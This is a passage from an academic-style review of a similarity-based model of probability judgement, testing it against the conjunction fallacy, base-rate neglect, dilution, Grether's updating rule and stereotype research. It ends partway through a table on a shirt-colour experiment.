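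For Danielle, Y is the set of humanities students and X is the set of literature students. If literature students make up a fifth of humanities students but half of the humanities students who fit her description, the person judges literature more probable when α is below about 0.57. The derivation doesn't depend on the word "and", so the conjunction and disjunction fallacies are the same error in this theory. With these invented numbers, someone whose α is 0.7 would get the cab and Linda problems wrong but not the Danielle problem.

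### Conjunction errors that the rule does not predict

The rule predicts no error when the evidence does not favour X within Y, as in the question about Björn Borg. There, the evidence is that he reaches the final, Y is that he loses the first set of the final, and X is that he loses the first set but wins the match. Both X and Y imply that he reached the final, so the evidence cannot make X more common within Y. Yet most people judged X more probable than Y.

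The rule can explain this result if the evidence includes Borg's record as a champion. Players who lose the first set but win the match are more likely to have such a record than players who lose the first set in general. But the theory does not specify which background facts count as evidence, so a researcher who chooses them after seeing the answers can explain almost any conjunction error.

Some conjunction errors are harder to explain this way. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) cites a 1991 study in which Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen asked people about imaginary aliens on other planets. People often committed the conjunction fallacy, although they had no stereotype to compare the aliens with. The reversed conditional therefore cannot be the only source of the error, though it may still explain the Linda problem, where the description clearly matters.

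### One departure behind several errors

*Representativeness and Belief Updating* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) identifies a single departure from Bayesian rationality, a tendency to favour hypotheses that are unlikely beforehand but occur relatively often together with the evidence. Its axioms describe a person who confuses the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. This model accounts for base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and the dilution effect. Slightly strengthening one axiom gives a Cobb–Douglas formula.

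More surprisingly, their axioms make this departure, the conjunction fallacy and the dilution effect equivalent. The three errors look quite different in the laboratory. The first involves two hypotheses of unequal frequency, the second a category and its part, and the third irrelevant information.

The 2018 formula is a convenient case in which to see how such an equivalence can arise, because each of the three appears exactly when α is below 1:

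- Suppose five of the people who fit a description are glassblowers and five are drivers, and that there are 10 glassblowers and 1,000 drivers in all. A Bayesian finds the two professions equally probable. The formula favours glassblowers by a factor of 100^(1−α), which is 10 at α = 0.5. This is the departure Yang and Zhao describe.
- If α is below 1, some nested events satisfy the inequality for the conjunction fallacy. It is enough for X to be rare within Y but nearly universal among the members of Y who fit the description.
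- Adding irrelevant evidence to the description multiplies S by a number below 1 if α is below 1, and otherwise leaves S unchanged.

If the equivalence holds, the same explanation covers conjunction errors and dilution, and someone who shows one but could never show the other violates the axioms. One error may still be more common than the other, because how often each appears depends on the events an experimenter chooses.

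Noor and Yang contrast this approach, which axiomatizes the departure directly, with their own, which attributes it to a lack of trust in the source.

### Irrelevant evidence

Let C be an irrelevant detail with probability r, independent of the hypothesis and of the other evidence. Adding it leaves the correct conditional at μ(A|B) and multiplies the reversed conditional by r, so

S(A,B∩C) = r^(1−α) · S(A,B)

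If a quarter of all people have the detail and α = 0.5, S falls by half, and it falls further for rarer details. The person will judge the man less likely to be a nurse after hearing that he has a brother called Tom, although the name is no evidence about his profession.

However, the detail lowers the judgement of every hypothesis by the same factor, so their ranking does not change, as robustness requires. The dilution shows up only when the person compares judgements based on different evidence, such as their judgements of "nurse" before and after learning the detail.

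Dick, the man whose description fitted engineers and lawyers equally well, is a hard case for this account. Take the group with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and suppose that the description fits a quarter of the men in each profession and that α = 0.5:

| Group with 30 engineers | No description | Dick's description |
|---|---|---|
| S for "engineer" | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| S for "lawyer" | 0.84 | 0.42 |
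| "Engineer" as a share of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Median answer for "engineer" | 30% | 50% |

The formula predicts that "engineer" will seem less probable after the description, but people judged it more probable. Every function f that Theorem 1 allows predicts that the judgement will fall or stay the same, because the description leaves the correct conditional at 0.3 and lowers the reversed one from 1 to 0.25.

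If people divide 100 per cent between the two professions in proportion to S, the table shows that their answer would be 40 per cent with or without the description, because the factor r^(1−α) cancels. The rule therefore predicts no change on this reading and a change in the wrong direction on the other.

Tversky's ratio model does better if people divide 100 per cent in this way. With equal weights and the same numbers, the share for "engineer" rises from 36 to 43 per cent. It approaches 50 per cent as the description becomes rarer, because a rare description makes the reversed conditional small for both professions. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of the two conditionals. In the group with 70 engineers, the share falls from 64 to 57 per cent. Both changes are in the direction Kahneman and Tversky observed. However, robustness fails, as it did with the nurses and potters.

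*Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment with the same pattern. Participants reported their beliefs several times as they received clues within a story, and irrelevant clues moved their beliefs towards maximal uncertainty. With two hypotheses, this means the less probable one must gain probability, which a common fall in S cannot produce.

### How common the evidence is

The formula also predicts a related bias when the evidence is informative. If two symptoms are equally good signs of a disease, the more common one appears in more patients with the disease. Its reversed conditional is therefore higher, and the person will judge the disease more probable given that symptom than given the rarer one. Learning researchers call this the cue-density effect, where the cue is the piece of evidence.

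Shavit cites a strong example from a 2011 experiment by Miguel Vadillo and colleagues. The outcome followed a common cue 59 per cent of the time in one group and a rare cue 81 per cent of the time in the other. Yet participants rated the outcome as more likely when the cue was common. The similarity-based rule can produce this reversal if α is low and the common cue was present in more of the cases where the outcome occurred. But the effect was absent when the same people rated how strongly the cue caused the outcome, so it depends on which judgement people make.

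Some evidence suggests that beliefs also depend on how common a signal is, even when the likelihood ratio stays the same. Noor and Yang report that Tashfeen Saeed (2026) made a signal proportionally rarer under both hypotheses and found that average beliefs changed. This conflicts with Bayes' rule. It also conflicts with the similarity-based rule if people divide 100 per cent between the hypotheses in proportion to S, but not if their answers follow S directly.

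In logarithms, the formula is

log S(A,B) = log μ(B|A) + α log μ(A) − α log μ(B)

The similarity-based rule multiplies the frequency of the hypothesis and the frequency of the evidence by the same weight, α. Shavit allows the two weights to differ and proposes an experiment to measure them separately, but nobody has run it yet. If people corrected fully for the frequency of the evidence but neglected the base rate of the hypothesis, the rule would be wrong, even though it can describe base-rate neglect.

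At α = 0.5, the formula is an equal-weighted geometric mean. *Adaptive non-interventional heuristics for covariation detection in causal induction* (Hattori and Oaksford, 2007) derives the same rule for judging associations from the phi coefficient, a standard measure of association, by assuming that both events are extremely rare. The rule therefore approximates how strongly two rare events are associated, but using it to judge probability is an error.

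### From a ranking to a stated probability

Experimenters usually ask for a number, but S gives only a ranking, and its values need not sum to 1 as probabilities do. With α = 0.5 and no evidence, S is 0.71 for both heads and tails of a fair coin. In the cab problem, the values for blue and green sum to 0.92. Reading the median answer of 0.80 as an estimate of S, or inferring from it that α is close to 0, therefore requires an assumption about how people turn similarity into a number.

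That assumption can greatly change the predicted answer. Suppose α is near 0 and the witness says "blue" for 80 per cent of blue cabs and 40 per cent of green ones. A person who states S directly will answer 0.80, which is the reversed conditional. A person who divides 100 per cent in proportion to S will answer 0.67, which is what Bayes' rule gives someone who treats blue and green cabs as equally common.

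Zultan (2026) argues in *Base-rate neglect* that researchers have treated two different mechanisms as one. Some people ignore prior probabilities, while others transpose the conditional. Both groups rank blue above green, so researchers cannot tell them apart using an α derived from rankings alone. Zhao interprets α as a measure of confusion between two conditionals, but a person could have a low α without confusing them.

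### Choosing α in advance

An experimenter can measure α from rankings alone. In the cab problem, they could keep the witness 80 per cent accurate and reduce the share of blue cabs until a participant finds the two colours equally probable. A Bayesian reaches that point when 20 per cent of cabs are blue, a participant with an α of 0.8 at 15 per cent, and one with an α of 0.5 at about 6 per cent.

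A value of α measured this way would allow a demanding test of the theory. Someone with α = 0.5 should commit the conjunction fallacy in a new problem whenever μ(X|Y∩D) exceeds the square root of μ(X|Y). If a tenth of bank tellers are feminists, that person should make the error when feminists make up more than about 32 per cent of the bank tellers who fit the description. The experimenter would have to supply these frequencies or ask participants for them, because the figures of 0.6 and 0.1 for Linda are only guesses.

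Without such a measurement, α can be set to fit almost any result. The theory does not predict who will have a low α or which problems will lower it, and it does not explain why the same person should have one value for the cab problem and another for the Linda problem. Far fewer people made the error in the Linda problem when Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked for a frequency instead of a probability. The formula does not predict this change, although one can describe it afterwards as a rise in α.

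## Do measured beliefs fit the rule?

Zhao's rule has one free number, α, so researchers can test it by fitting a formula with two free numbers and checking whether the second one is needed. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, introduced such a formula to find out whether people really ignore base rates. For two rival hypotheses, Grether's rule is

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

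Bayes' rule is the case c = d = 1. If c is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, which Benjamin calls underinference. If d is below 1, the person neglects the base rate. When the two hypotheses have equal base rates, the prior odds are 1 and d makes no difference, so an experimenter can measure c alone. When the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well, c makes no difference and the experimenter can measure d.

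In Zhao's rule, the ratio of two similarities is the likelihood ratio times the prior odds raised to the power α. If people state odds in proportion to S, this is Grether's rule with c = 1 and d = α. It then predicts that people underweight base rates but give the evidence its proper weight.

A weaker prediction, that d is at most c, holds even if S only ranks hypotheses. A person who follows Grether's rule favours A when (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d is above 1. Taking the c-th root shows that this happens exactly when likelihood ratio × (prior odds)^(d/c) is above 1. Choices between two hypotheses therefore reveal only the ratio d/c, which corresponds to α and so cannot exceed 1.

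### Bingo cages

Grether saw flaws in the psychologists' evidence against Bayes' rule. Stories about engineers and lawyers let participants fill in details of their own, so he used bingo cages, whose workings anyone can see. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, while cage B held three of each. A draw from a third cage determined which of the two was used, and the experimenter announced beforehand whether the chance of using cage A was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Participants then saw six balls drawn with replacement and said which cage they thought the balls came from.

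Six draws with four N's match cage A exactly, and six with three N's match cage B, so anyone who judges by resemblance will choose the matching cage whatever the base rate. Grether found that people who were inexperienced, or who had no money at stake, underweighted the base rate as the psychologists had predicted. The evidence was less clear for experienced people with money at stake.

El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, analysed 4,520 choices of this kind by 257 students at four colleges in and around Los Angeles. Half the students received a flat fee. The others earned a $10 bonus if they had picked the right cage in one task, chosen at random. Their published counts allow a close comparison, because in six of the situations the correct odds are about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the right cage:

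| Chance of cage A | N's in six draws | Right choice | Share choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | B | 14% |
| 2/3 | 2 | B | 23% |
| 1/3 | 4 | B | 38% |
| 1/2 | 4 | A | 21% |
| 1/3 | 5 | A | 25% |
| 2/3 | 3 | A | 43% |

A Bayesian would find all six situations about equally hard. The students made the most mistakes in the two where the sample matched one cage exactly but the base rate made the other cage more probable. If α is below about 0.49, these are also the only two in which Zhao's rule predicts a wrong choice.

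El-Gamal and Grether then asked which rules individual students were following. They assumed that each student had a cutoff for each base rate, choosing cage A if the number of N's was above it, and now and then chose at random. Their method looked for the few sets of cutoffs that best described everyone, with a penalty for each extra set:

| Rules allowed | Bayes' rule | Ignore the base rate | Overweight the base rate |
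|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 63% | 37% | – |
| Three | 47% | 36% | 17% |

After the penalty was applied, two rules gave the best fit for the whole group. Among students who could earn a bonus, 68 per cent were classed as Bayesian, compared with 58 per cent of those paid a flat fee. The bonus group also chose at random less often. El-Gamal and Grether concluded that Bayes' rule is the rule people are most likely to use, although not everyone uses it.

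That conclusion overstates the support for Bayes' rule, because six draws and three base rates cannot distinguish a Bayesian from someone with a mild bias. Anyone who follows Zhao's rule with an α above about 0.51 makes the same choices as a Bayesian in every situation the students faced. A student with an α of 0.6 would get the cab problem wrong and still count as Bayesian here. The third group's choices are a problem for Zhao's rule because they require an α above 1.5, which his axioms do not allow.

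The same person may also use different rules in different problems. In Grether's follow-up with bingo cages, *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic*, participants seemed to use different strategies in equivalent problems depending on which balls they had seen. If so, a value of α measured in one problem may not apply to another.

### Too little weight on the evidence

Researchers have to ask people to state probabilities to find out whether c is 1, because choices between cages cannot show this. Edwards gave the example of two urns, one with 70 per cent red chips and the other with 70 per cent blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue from it. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 per cent, but it is 97 per cent.

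Benjamin combined the results of many experiments like this one. With equal base rates, c averaged 0.20 overall and 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. At those values, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by only 1.7 and 2.9 respectively. *Base-Rate Neglect: Foundations and Implications* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reports that his estimates of d, which allow for the weak response to evidence, averaged 0.61 overall and 0.43 with payment. In experiments that showed people a series of samples and asked for a new probability after each one, c was 0.53 and d was 0.88.

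The prediction that people underweight base rates is therefore right, and the prediction that they give evidence its full weight is wrong. How much this matters depends on why c is low. Suppose a person combines the two conditionals with weights that need not add up to 1:

S(A,B) = μ(A|B)^a · μ(B|A)^b

The likelihood ratio affects both conditionals, while the prior odds affect only the correct one. Dividing by the same expression for a rival hypothesis therefore gives Grether's rule with c = a + b and d = a. If a and b are both small, the person's odds are closer to even than Zhao's rule implies, but the person ranks hypotheses as his rule does with α = a/(a + b). A low c by itself would then reflect how people use numbers and would not contradict the theory of rankings.

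The averages do not fit this version either, because d is larger than c:

| Experiments | c | d | Implied weight on the reversed conditional, c − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, all | 0.20 | 0.61 | −0.41 |
| One sample, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Series of samples | 0.53 | 0.88 | −0.35 |

A negative weight means that, when the correct conditional stays the same, a person judges a hypothesis less probable if it makes the evidence more likely. This is the opposite of confusing a conditional with its reverse, and it violates Zhao's monotonicity axiom. The paid experiments are a borderline case because their weight of −0.05 is well within the margin of error.

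The averages conceal a large effect of sample size, however. When people saw only one signal, c was 0.70, or 0.86 with payment, and both figures are higher than the corresponding averages for d. All nine papers that varied the size of the sample and allow a comparison found that c falls as the sample grows. Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 experiment is the most extreme. One deck had two-thirds of its cards marked "a" and one-third marked "b", and the other deck had the reverse. Three groups judged the probability that a sample came from the first deck:

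| Sample | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 a's, 4 b's | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

Resemblance in Kahneman and Tversky's sense explains this easily, because two-thirds of the cards are a's in all three samples. Zhao's formula can't explain it, because it uses the correct likelihoods, which take full account of the number of cards. Defining resemblance as overlap therefore removes one of the main errors that the heuristic was meant to explain. The experiment may exaggerate the error, though. Benjamin notes that the median answers were the same when one deck was five-sixths a's and the other five-sixths b's, and suggests that many people simply reported the proportion of a's in the sample.

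Experiments with a single signal test Zhao's formula most directly. If one draw from Edwards's urns is red, the probability that the urn is mostly red is 70 per cent, and the probability of a red chip from that urn is also 70 per cent. Since these two conditional probabilities are equal, S is 0.7 for any α, and the formula predicts an answer of 70 per cent whether people state S itself or divide 100 per cent in proportion to it. A c of 0.86 implies an answer of 67 per cent, and a c of 0.70 implies 64. People do underreact slightly here, and confusion between the two conditional probabilities cannot be the reason.

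### When support lowers confidence

Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin study a rule whose formula matches Zhao's when there are two hypotheses, c = 1 and d is below 1. They interpret it as a tendency to underuse beliefs held before the latest news, without reference to similarity. Under this rule, evidence in favour of a hypothesis can make a person less confident of it.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 90 per cent chance of being true, so the prior odds are 9, and the evidence favours it by 1.5 to 1. A Bayesian multiplies the two and gets odds of 13.5, or 93 per cent. With d = 0.5, the person uses the square root of the prior odds, which is 3, and gets 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, or 82 per cent. Confidence falls although the evidence is favourable. In general this happens when

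likelihood ratio < (prior odds)^(1−d)

so with these numbers any evidence weaker than 3 to 1 lowers confidence. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin call this the extreme moderation effect. It follows from neglecting the base rate even when the base rate and the evidence agree, whereas the cab problem and most other well-known examples have them conflict.

In life, evidence agrees with the base rate more often than it conflicts with it. In their medical example, 5 per cent of people have a disease, and a test is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not a person has it. A person who completely ignores the base rate will be 90 per cent sure of being healthy after a negative result, even though they should have been 95 per cent sure before taking the test.

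Few experiments have tested whether measured beliefs fit the rule. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin know of only two that stated base rates as numbers, asked for probabilities and included cases in which the base rate and the other evidence favoured the same answer. In one of them, by Bar-Hillel, eight of ten urns held mostly blue beads, and three of four beads drawn from an urn chosen at random were blue. The most common estimate of the probability that this urn held mostly blue beads was 75 per cent, which is below the base rate of 80 per cent. The correct answer was 97 per cent.

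Dale Griffin and Tversky ran the other in 1992. Participants judged whether a coin was biased towards heads (60 per cent heads when spun) or towards tails (40 per cent heads), given a base rate and the result of ten spins. Some of the median answers for "biased towards heads", with the correct answers in brackets, were:

| Heads in ten spins | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
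| 5 | 23% (10%) | 50% (50%) | 60% (90%) |
| 6 | 45% (20%) | 60% (69%) | 70% (95%) |
| 7 | 60% (36%) | 70% (84%) | 85% (98%) |
| 8 | 80% (55%) | 80% (92%) | 93% (99%) |
| 9 | 85% (74%) | 90% (96%) | 99% (over 99%) |

The right-hand column shows the moderation effect. Six or seven heads support the hypothesis, yet the median answers, 70 and 85 per cent respectively, are below the base rate of 90 per cent. Five heads are no evidence either way, yet the median answer fell from the base rate to 60 per cent.

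Whether Zhao's rule predicts this depends on how people answer before they see any evidence. Even then, the rule shrinks the prior odds. At α = 0.5 it turns odds of 9 (90 per cent) into 3 (75 per cent), and weak support raises this to 82 per cent. Confidence therefore falls only if people state the base rate correctly without evidence and switch to similarity when they get some. They do seem to do this, since Kahneman and Tversky's participants correctly answered 30 and 70 per cent for a man they knew nothing about, but the switch is an addition to the theory. If people state S itself, the rule does predict that weak support can lower confidence in a hypothesis. But it then fails as it did with Dick, because five heads raised the answer from 10 to 23 per cent when heads bias was the less probable hypothesis.

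The middle column shows the low c again, as every answer matches the percentage of heads in the sample. This makes it risky to estimate α on the assumption that c is 1. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin calculated the α implied by each median on that assumption and got values from −1.5 to 1.9. The negative values came from cases with a base rate of 67 per cent and six or more heads. People responded too little to the heads. With c fixed at 1, the formula can match their answers only if α is negative, which counts the base rate as evidence for tails.

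The rule is also hard to reconcile with how people ranked different samples. With equal base rates, they were more confident after nine heads than after six. But a coin biased towards heads gives exactly six heads in ten about 25 per cent of the time and exactly nine only 4 per cent, so the reversed conditional is much lower for nine. S is higher for nine heads only if α is above about 0.85. Yet with a base rate of 10 per cent, the median participant thought heads bias more likely than not after seven heads, which requires an α below about 0.74, so no single value fits both results. The conflict disappears if people treat the evidence as a particular sequence of heads and tails, because the biased coin is more likely to produce a given sequence with nine heads than one with six. But the participants judged numbers of heads, and Zhao's theory gives no reason to use a sequence instead.

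The two theories make different predictions when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose hypotheses A and B start out equally probable, one signal favours A by 4 to 1, and the next favours B by 4 to 1. In Zhao's theory, the signals combine into one body of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, so the person ends at even odds. In the theory of Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, the belief formed after the first signal becomes the new prior, which the person also neglects. With d = 0.5, the odds of A go from 1 to 4, and then to √4 × 1/4 = 1/2, so the latest signal counts for more. The average d of 0.88 in experiments with a series of samples supports this second theory, because most of the priors were the participants' own earlier answers.

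### Preserving the order of the evidence

Grether's rule began as a convenient regression, without axioms. Chan supplies some in *An Axiomatic Model and Test of Belief Updating* (2026), based on the idea that updating should preserve the order of likelihood ratios. With two hypotheses, if one signal favours A more strongly than another, the person's odds on A must be higher after the stronger signal. A similar condition on priors requires that someone who starts with higher odds on A also ends with higher odds after the same signal.

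Chan proves that the conditions on signals and priors together characterise Grether's rule. Bayes' rule requires the condition on signals and the martingale property, which says that a person's average posterior equals their prior. In the medical example, the 14 per cent of people who test positive should believe they have a 32 per cent chance of being ill, and the other 86 per cent should believe they have a chance of about half a per cent. Across everyone tested, these beliefs average 5 per cent, which is the base rate. If everyone ignores the base rate, the two groups' beliefs are 90 and 10 per cent, and the average is 21 per cent.

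In Chan's experiment, participants broadly obeyed the conditions on order, which he takes as support for Grether's rule. This supports Zhao's rule only indirectly. With two hypotheses and odds proportional to S, Zhao's formula satisfies both conditions for every α, but so does Grether's rule with any other positive c and d.

People break the condition on signals when a small sample looks more lopsided than a large one. Benjamin describes an experiment by Jonathan Evans and A. E. Dusoir, who asked whether eight heads and two tails are stronger evidence of a bias towards heads than 70 heads and 30 tails. When the choice is between two mirror-image coins, like Griffin and Tversky's, only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters, so the large sample, with a difference of 40 rather than 6, is stronger evidence. More than two-thirds of participants chose the small sample in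 comparisons like this, and Grether's rule cannot produce that answer with any fixed, positive c.

### Inferring a state and forecasting an outcome

Most of the estimates so far come from experiments in which people infer a hidden state, such as which urn the chips came from. Research on forecasts, including surveys of investors and professional forecasters, often finds instead that people overreact to recent news. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, compared the two kinds of judgement by asking the same people to make both from the same information.

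Their 279 participants in the main experiment considered imaginary firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants either gave the probability that the firm was good or forecast its growth in the next month. The two answers should be the same number, because someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the firm is good should forecast 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. The instructions gave this formula, and participants had to pass a test on it.

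In the 2024 version of the paper, Fan and colleagues reported these results:

| | Inferring the state | Forecasting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that underreacted | 61% | 40% |
| Answers that overreacted | 24% | 54% |
| Average change in belief (correct: 23.3) | 14.3 | 32.7 |

The gap seems to come from people using different shortcuts for the two tasks. When inferring the state, they most often left their belief unchanged, doing so in 30 per cent of answers, compared with 22 per cent of forecasts. Another 20 per cent of forecasts were exactly 100 after a good month or 0 after a bad one, and 12 per cent repeated the growth figure that the participant had just seen. Reminding people of their answer about the state while they made the forecast had little effect.

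A further experiment by Fan and colleagues rules out a possible explanation for part of this, which is that people follow Zhao's rule and neglect the base rates of the outcomes. Very high growth is rare overall but more common after a good month, so someone who neglects these base rates will expect too much of it. In the new experiment, the outcome was certain to be 100 for a good firm and 0 for a bad one, so "the outcome will be 100" and "the firm is good" were the same event. Any theory that assigns judgements to events has to give them the same probability, whatever the value of α, but the average change in belief was 13.4 for the state and 34.1 for the outcome.

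The gap was smaller in a version where the signal and the outcome were just "up" or "down". After the researchers rescaled these forecasts to make them comparable with the inferences, forecasts moved by 14.2 on average and inferences by 11.0. The correct figure was 18.7. People therefore underreacted on average in both tasks, so overreaction is not a general feature of forecasts.

Fan and colleagues argue that people rely on whichever number in the problem looks most like the number they have to give. A growth figure can serve directly as the answer to a question about growth, but not to one about probability. When the researchers reworded the question about the state so that its answer also looked like a profit figure, the shortcuts became more common on that question and the gap narrowed. This effect depends on similarity between a cue and a question, whereas Zhao's theory is about similarity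 between a hypothesis and the evidence for it.

### Would a free weight on the evidence help?

Zhao's rule fits best in the setting Kahneman and Tversky first studied, where people choose between two hypotheses and a small amount of evidence resembles one while the base rate favours the other. Even there, Grether's bingo-cage experiments clearly support it only for people who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. The rule's numerical form does not fit measured beliefs even when the base rates are equal and only the evidence distinguishes the hypotheses.

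Adding a constant c would repair some of this. It would allow for people whose stated odds are too close to even, and the theory would still make a testable prediction, that d is no larger than c. This prediction seems to hold for single signals but not for larger samples, although the comparison is rough because the estimates of d come from samples of many sizes.

However, no constant value of c fits all of these results. In the card experiment, c had to fall from 0.54 to 0.06 as the sample grew, and for the imaginary firms it had to be below 1 for one question and above 1 for another about the same event. A c that changes with the sample and the wording can fit all the results, but only once they are known. Benjamin accepts this and uses c and d only to describe how far answers depart from Bayes' rule, not to explain why.

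Measuring c in advance would give it some content. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin did roughly this with Griffin and Tversky's coin data. They used the answers at equal base rates to estimate how people read each sample, then calculated d from the other answers. All but one of the values of d were between 0 and 1, as base-rate neglect requires. But they were spread widely, from 0 to 1.02, so no single α describes the median participant, even when the response to evidence is measured separately for each sample.

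## Does representative mean similar, or distinctive?

In Zhao's rule, resemblance means overlap between two events. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman instead said that a trait represents a class if it is "very diagnostic", meaning that it is much more common in that class than in a relevant comparison class. A trait can therefore represent a group in which it is rare. In one of their examples, being divorced four times represents Hollywood actresses better than voting Democratic does. More actresses vote Democratic than have divorced four times, but voting Democratic does little to set them apart from other people.

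### Representativeness as evidence

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, turned this idea into a formula. An observation d represents a hypothesis h to the extent that it is evidence for h against the alternatives:

R(d,h) = log [P(d|h) / P(d|not-h)]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes

log posterior odds = R(d,h) + log prior odds

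so R measures how far the observation should move a belief, whatever the belief was beforehand. If h has several rivals, P(d|not-h) is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities.

Suppose a coin is probably fair but may be two-headed or may land heads 60 per cent of the time, and that these two alternatives are equally probable. A fair coin produces HHHHH and HHTHT with the same probability, 0.031. The average likelihood under the alternatives is 0.54 for HHHHH, because a two-headed coin always produces it, but only 0.017 for HHTHT. R is therefore −2.85 for HHHHH and 0.59 for HHTHT, which matches the intuition that only HHTHT looks as if it came from a fair coin.

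Likelihood alone cannot explain such intuitions. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed 138 students thirty machine parts of different sizes and asked how well three small samples represented them. The most likely sample, in which every part was close to average size, scored 5.2 out of 10. A sample about as varied as the whole set scored 7.1. Other students gave three robins a lower score than a robin, an eagle and a seagull, even though a single robin was the most representative bird. The formula explains both results because a uniform sample is better evidence for some narrower population than for the whole one.

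They then compared three measures of representativeness on two larger sets of judgements. In the first, 278 students rated how well four sequences of eight tosses represented four kinds of coin: fair, always alternating, mostly heads and always heads. The second came from an earlier study by Daniel Osherson and colleagues, in which people judged 45 arguments that a property of three mammals, such as horses, cows and rhinos, must hold for all mammals. The table gives each measure's correlation with the judgements:

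| Measure | Coin sequences | Sets of mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood | 0.87 | −0.31 |
| Similarity | 0.92 | 0.88 or −0.26 |

The two figures for similarity among mammals come from two methods of comparing a sample with a whole category. The better method matches each mammal with the most similar animal in the sample, while the other adds up all the similarities.

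The likelihood ratio clearly beat likelihood on the mammals but did not clearly beat similarity on either set. Tenenbaum and Griffiths prefer the likelihood ratio because one definition covers both sets, while the similarity measures needed fitted weights for the coins and a choice between two versions for the mammals. They suggest that similarity may describe how people make these judgements, and that the likelihood ratio may explain why this method works.

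The coin data are also limited, because the students may simply have rated how probable each coin was. Tenenbaum and Griffiths assumed that the four kinds of coin were equally probable beforehand, and in that case the likelihood ratio ranks all the pairings of sequence and coin in the same order as the posterior probability does.

### Filling in the details

The likelihood ratio is a sound measure of evidence, so it does not by itself explain mistakes about probability. In *What Comes to Mind* (2009; final version 2010), Gennaioli and Shleifer traced such mistakes to the details people imagine. "Linda is a bank teller" leaves open whether she is a feminist. In their model, a person fills the gap with the most representative scenario, meaning the one that best predicts the hypothesis, forgets the rest, and then calculates correctly with what remains. They call this local thinking.

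Their own Linda example works as follows, with invented headcounts that keep their proportions. Of the people who were student activists like Linda, 30 are now bank tellers and 100 are social workers:

| Former activists | Feminist | Not feminist |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 20 | 10 |
| Social workers | 90 | 10 |

Bank tellers make up 18 per cent of the feminists and 50 per cent of the others, so the representative bank teller is not a feminist. Someone who hears "bank teller" therefore thinks only of the 10 non-feminist tellers. "Feminist bank teller" already specifies that the person is a feminist, so the listener thinks of all 20 feminist tellers, and the description seems twice as probable as "bank teller". The same person also neglects base rates. The representative social worker is a feminist, so the odds of bank teller to social worker seem to be 10 to 90 instead of 30 to 100.

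In this model, the conjunction fallacy can arise only if the representative scenario is not the most common one. Here two-thirds of the bank tellers are feminists, yet the person imagines one who is not. Zhao's rule does not require this. Suppose that a tenth of all bank tellers are feminists, but 40 per cent of the bank tellers who fit Linda's description are. Someone with α = 0.5 would still commit the fallacy, while a local thinker choosing between "feminist" and "not feminist" would not. An experimenter could therefore test the two theories against each other by supplying these frequencies.

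An unlikely stereotype can cause a very large error. Gennaioli and Shleifer use the story of George McGovern, who ordered milk with a kosher hot dog while campaigning in New York in 1972, unaware that a kosher meal cannot combine milk and meat. In their illustration, 454 of every 1,000 candidates who would do this are qualified for office, but only 24 of those 454 know Jewish customs well. Of the 546 unqualified candidates, 520 do not know the customs. A voter who pictures qualified candidates as familiar with the customs and unqualified ones as unfamiliar compares 24 with 520, and so puts the chance that the candidate is qualified at 4 per cent instead of 45.

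Local thinking can also explain errors that involve no evidence. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people thought an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people was more probable than a flood somewhere in North America that drowned as many. Zhao's theory rules this error out, because people have no conditional probability to reverse. On Gennaioli and Shleifer's account, "flood" makes people think of storms, which rarely kill so many, and the longer description reminds them that an earthquake, a deadlier cause, can also produce a flood.

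The cab problem is the opposite case. Zhao's rule explains it easily, but Gennaioli and Shleifer concede that their model does not explain it directly. Zhao considers this a general weakness of theories based on imperfect recall, because people have little to recall when a problem states all the relevant probabilities.

### Exaggerating real differences

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015), in *Stereotypes*, applied the same idea to beliefs about groups. They define how representative a type t is of a group G as the ratio of its frequency in G to its frequency in a comparison group, −G:

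R(t,G) = P(t|G) / P(t|−G)

People then give too much weight to the types with high ratios. In one version of the model, the believed share of type t is proportional to

P(t|G) × R(t,G)^θ

and the shares of all types add up to 1. At θ = 0 beliefs are correct, and a larger θ means more distortion.

For example, 17.4 per cent of Floridians are 65 or older, compared with 13.1 per cent of Americans. That age group has the highest ratio, about 1.33, although it is the smallest of the four groups that Bordalo and colleagues list. With θ = 1, people would believe its share was about 23 per cent, so the stereotype of the elderly Floridian exaggerates a real difference.

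Their laboratory test changed the comparison group but kept the target group the same. For 15 seconds, 301 participants saw 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys. In the control condition, each group had 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other condition, the boys' green shirts were blue, so only girls wore green. The researchers varied which colour was used for which role. Participants then had to recall the most common shirt colour in each group.

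| | Same colours in both groups | One colour unique to each group |
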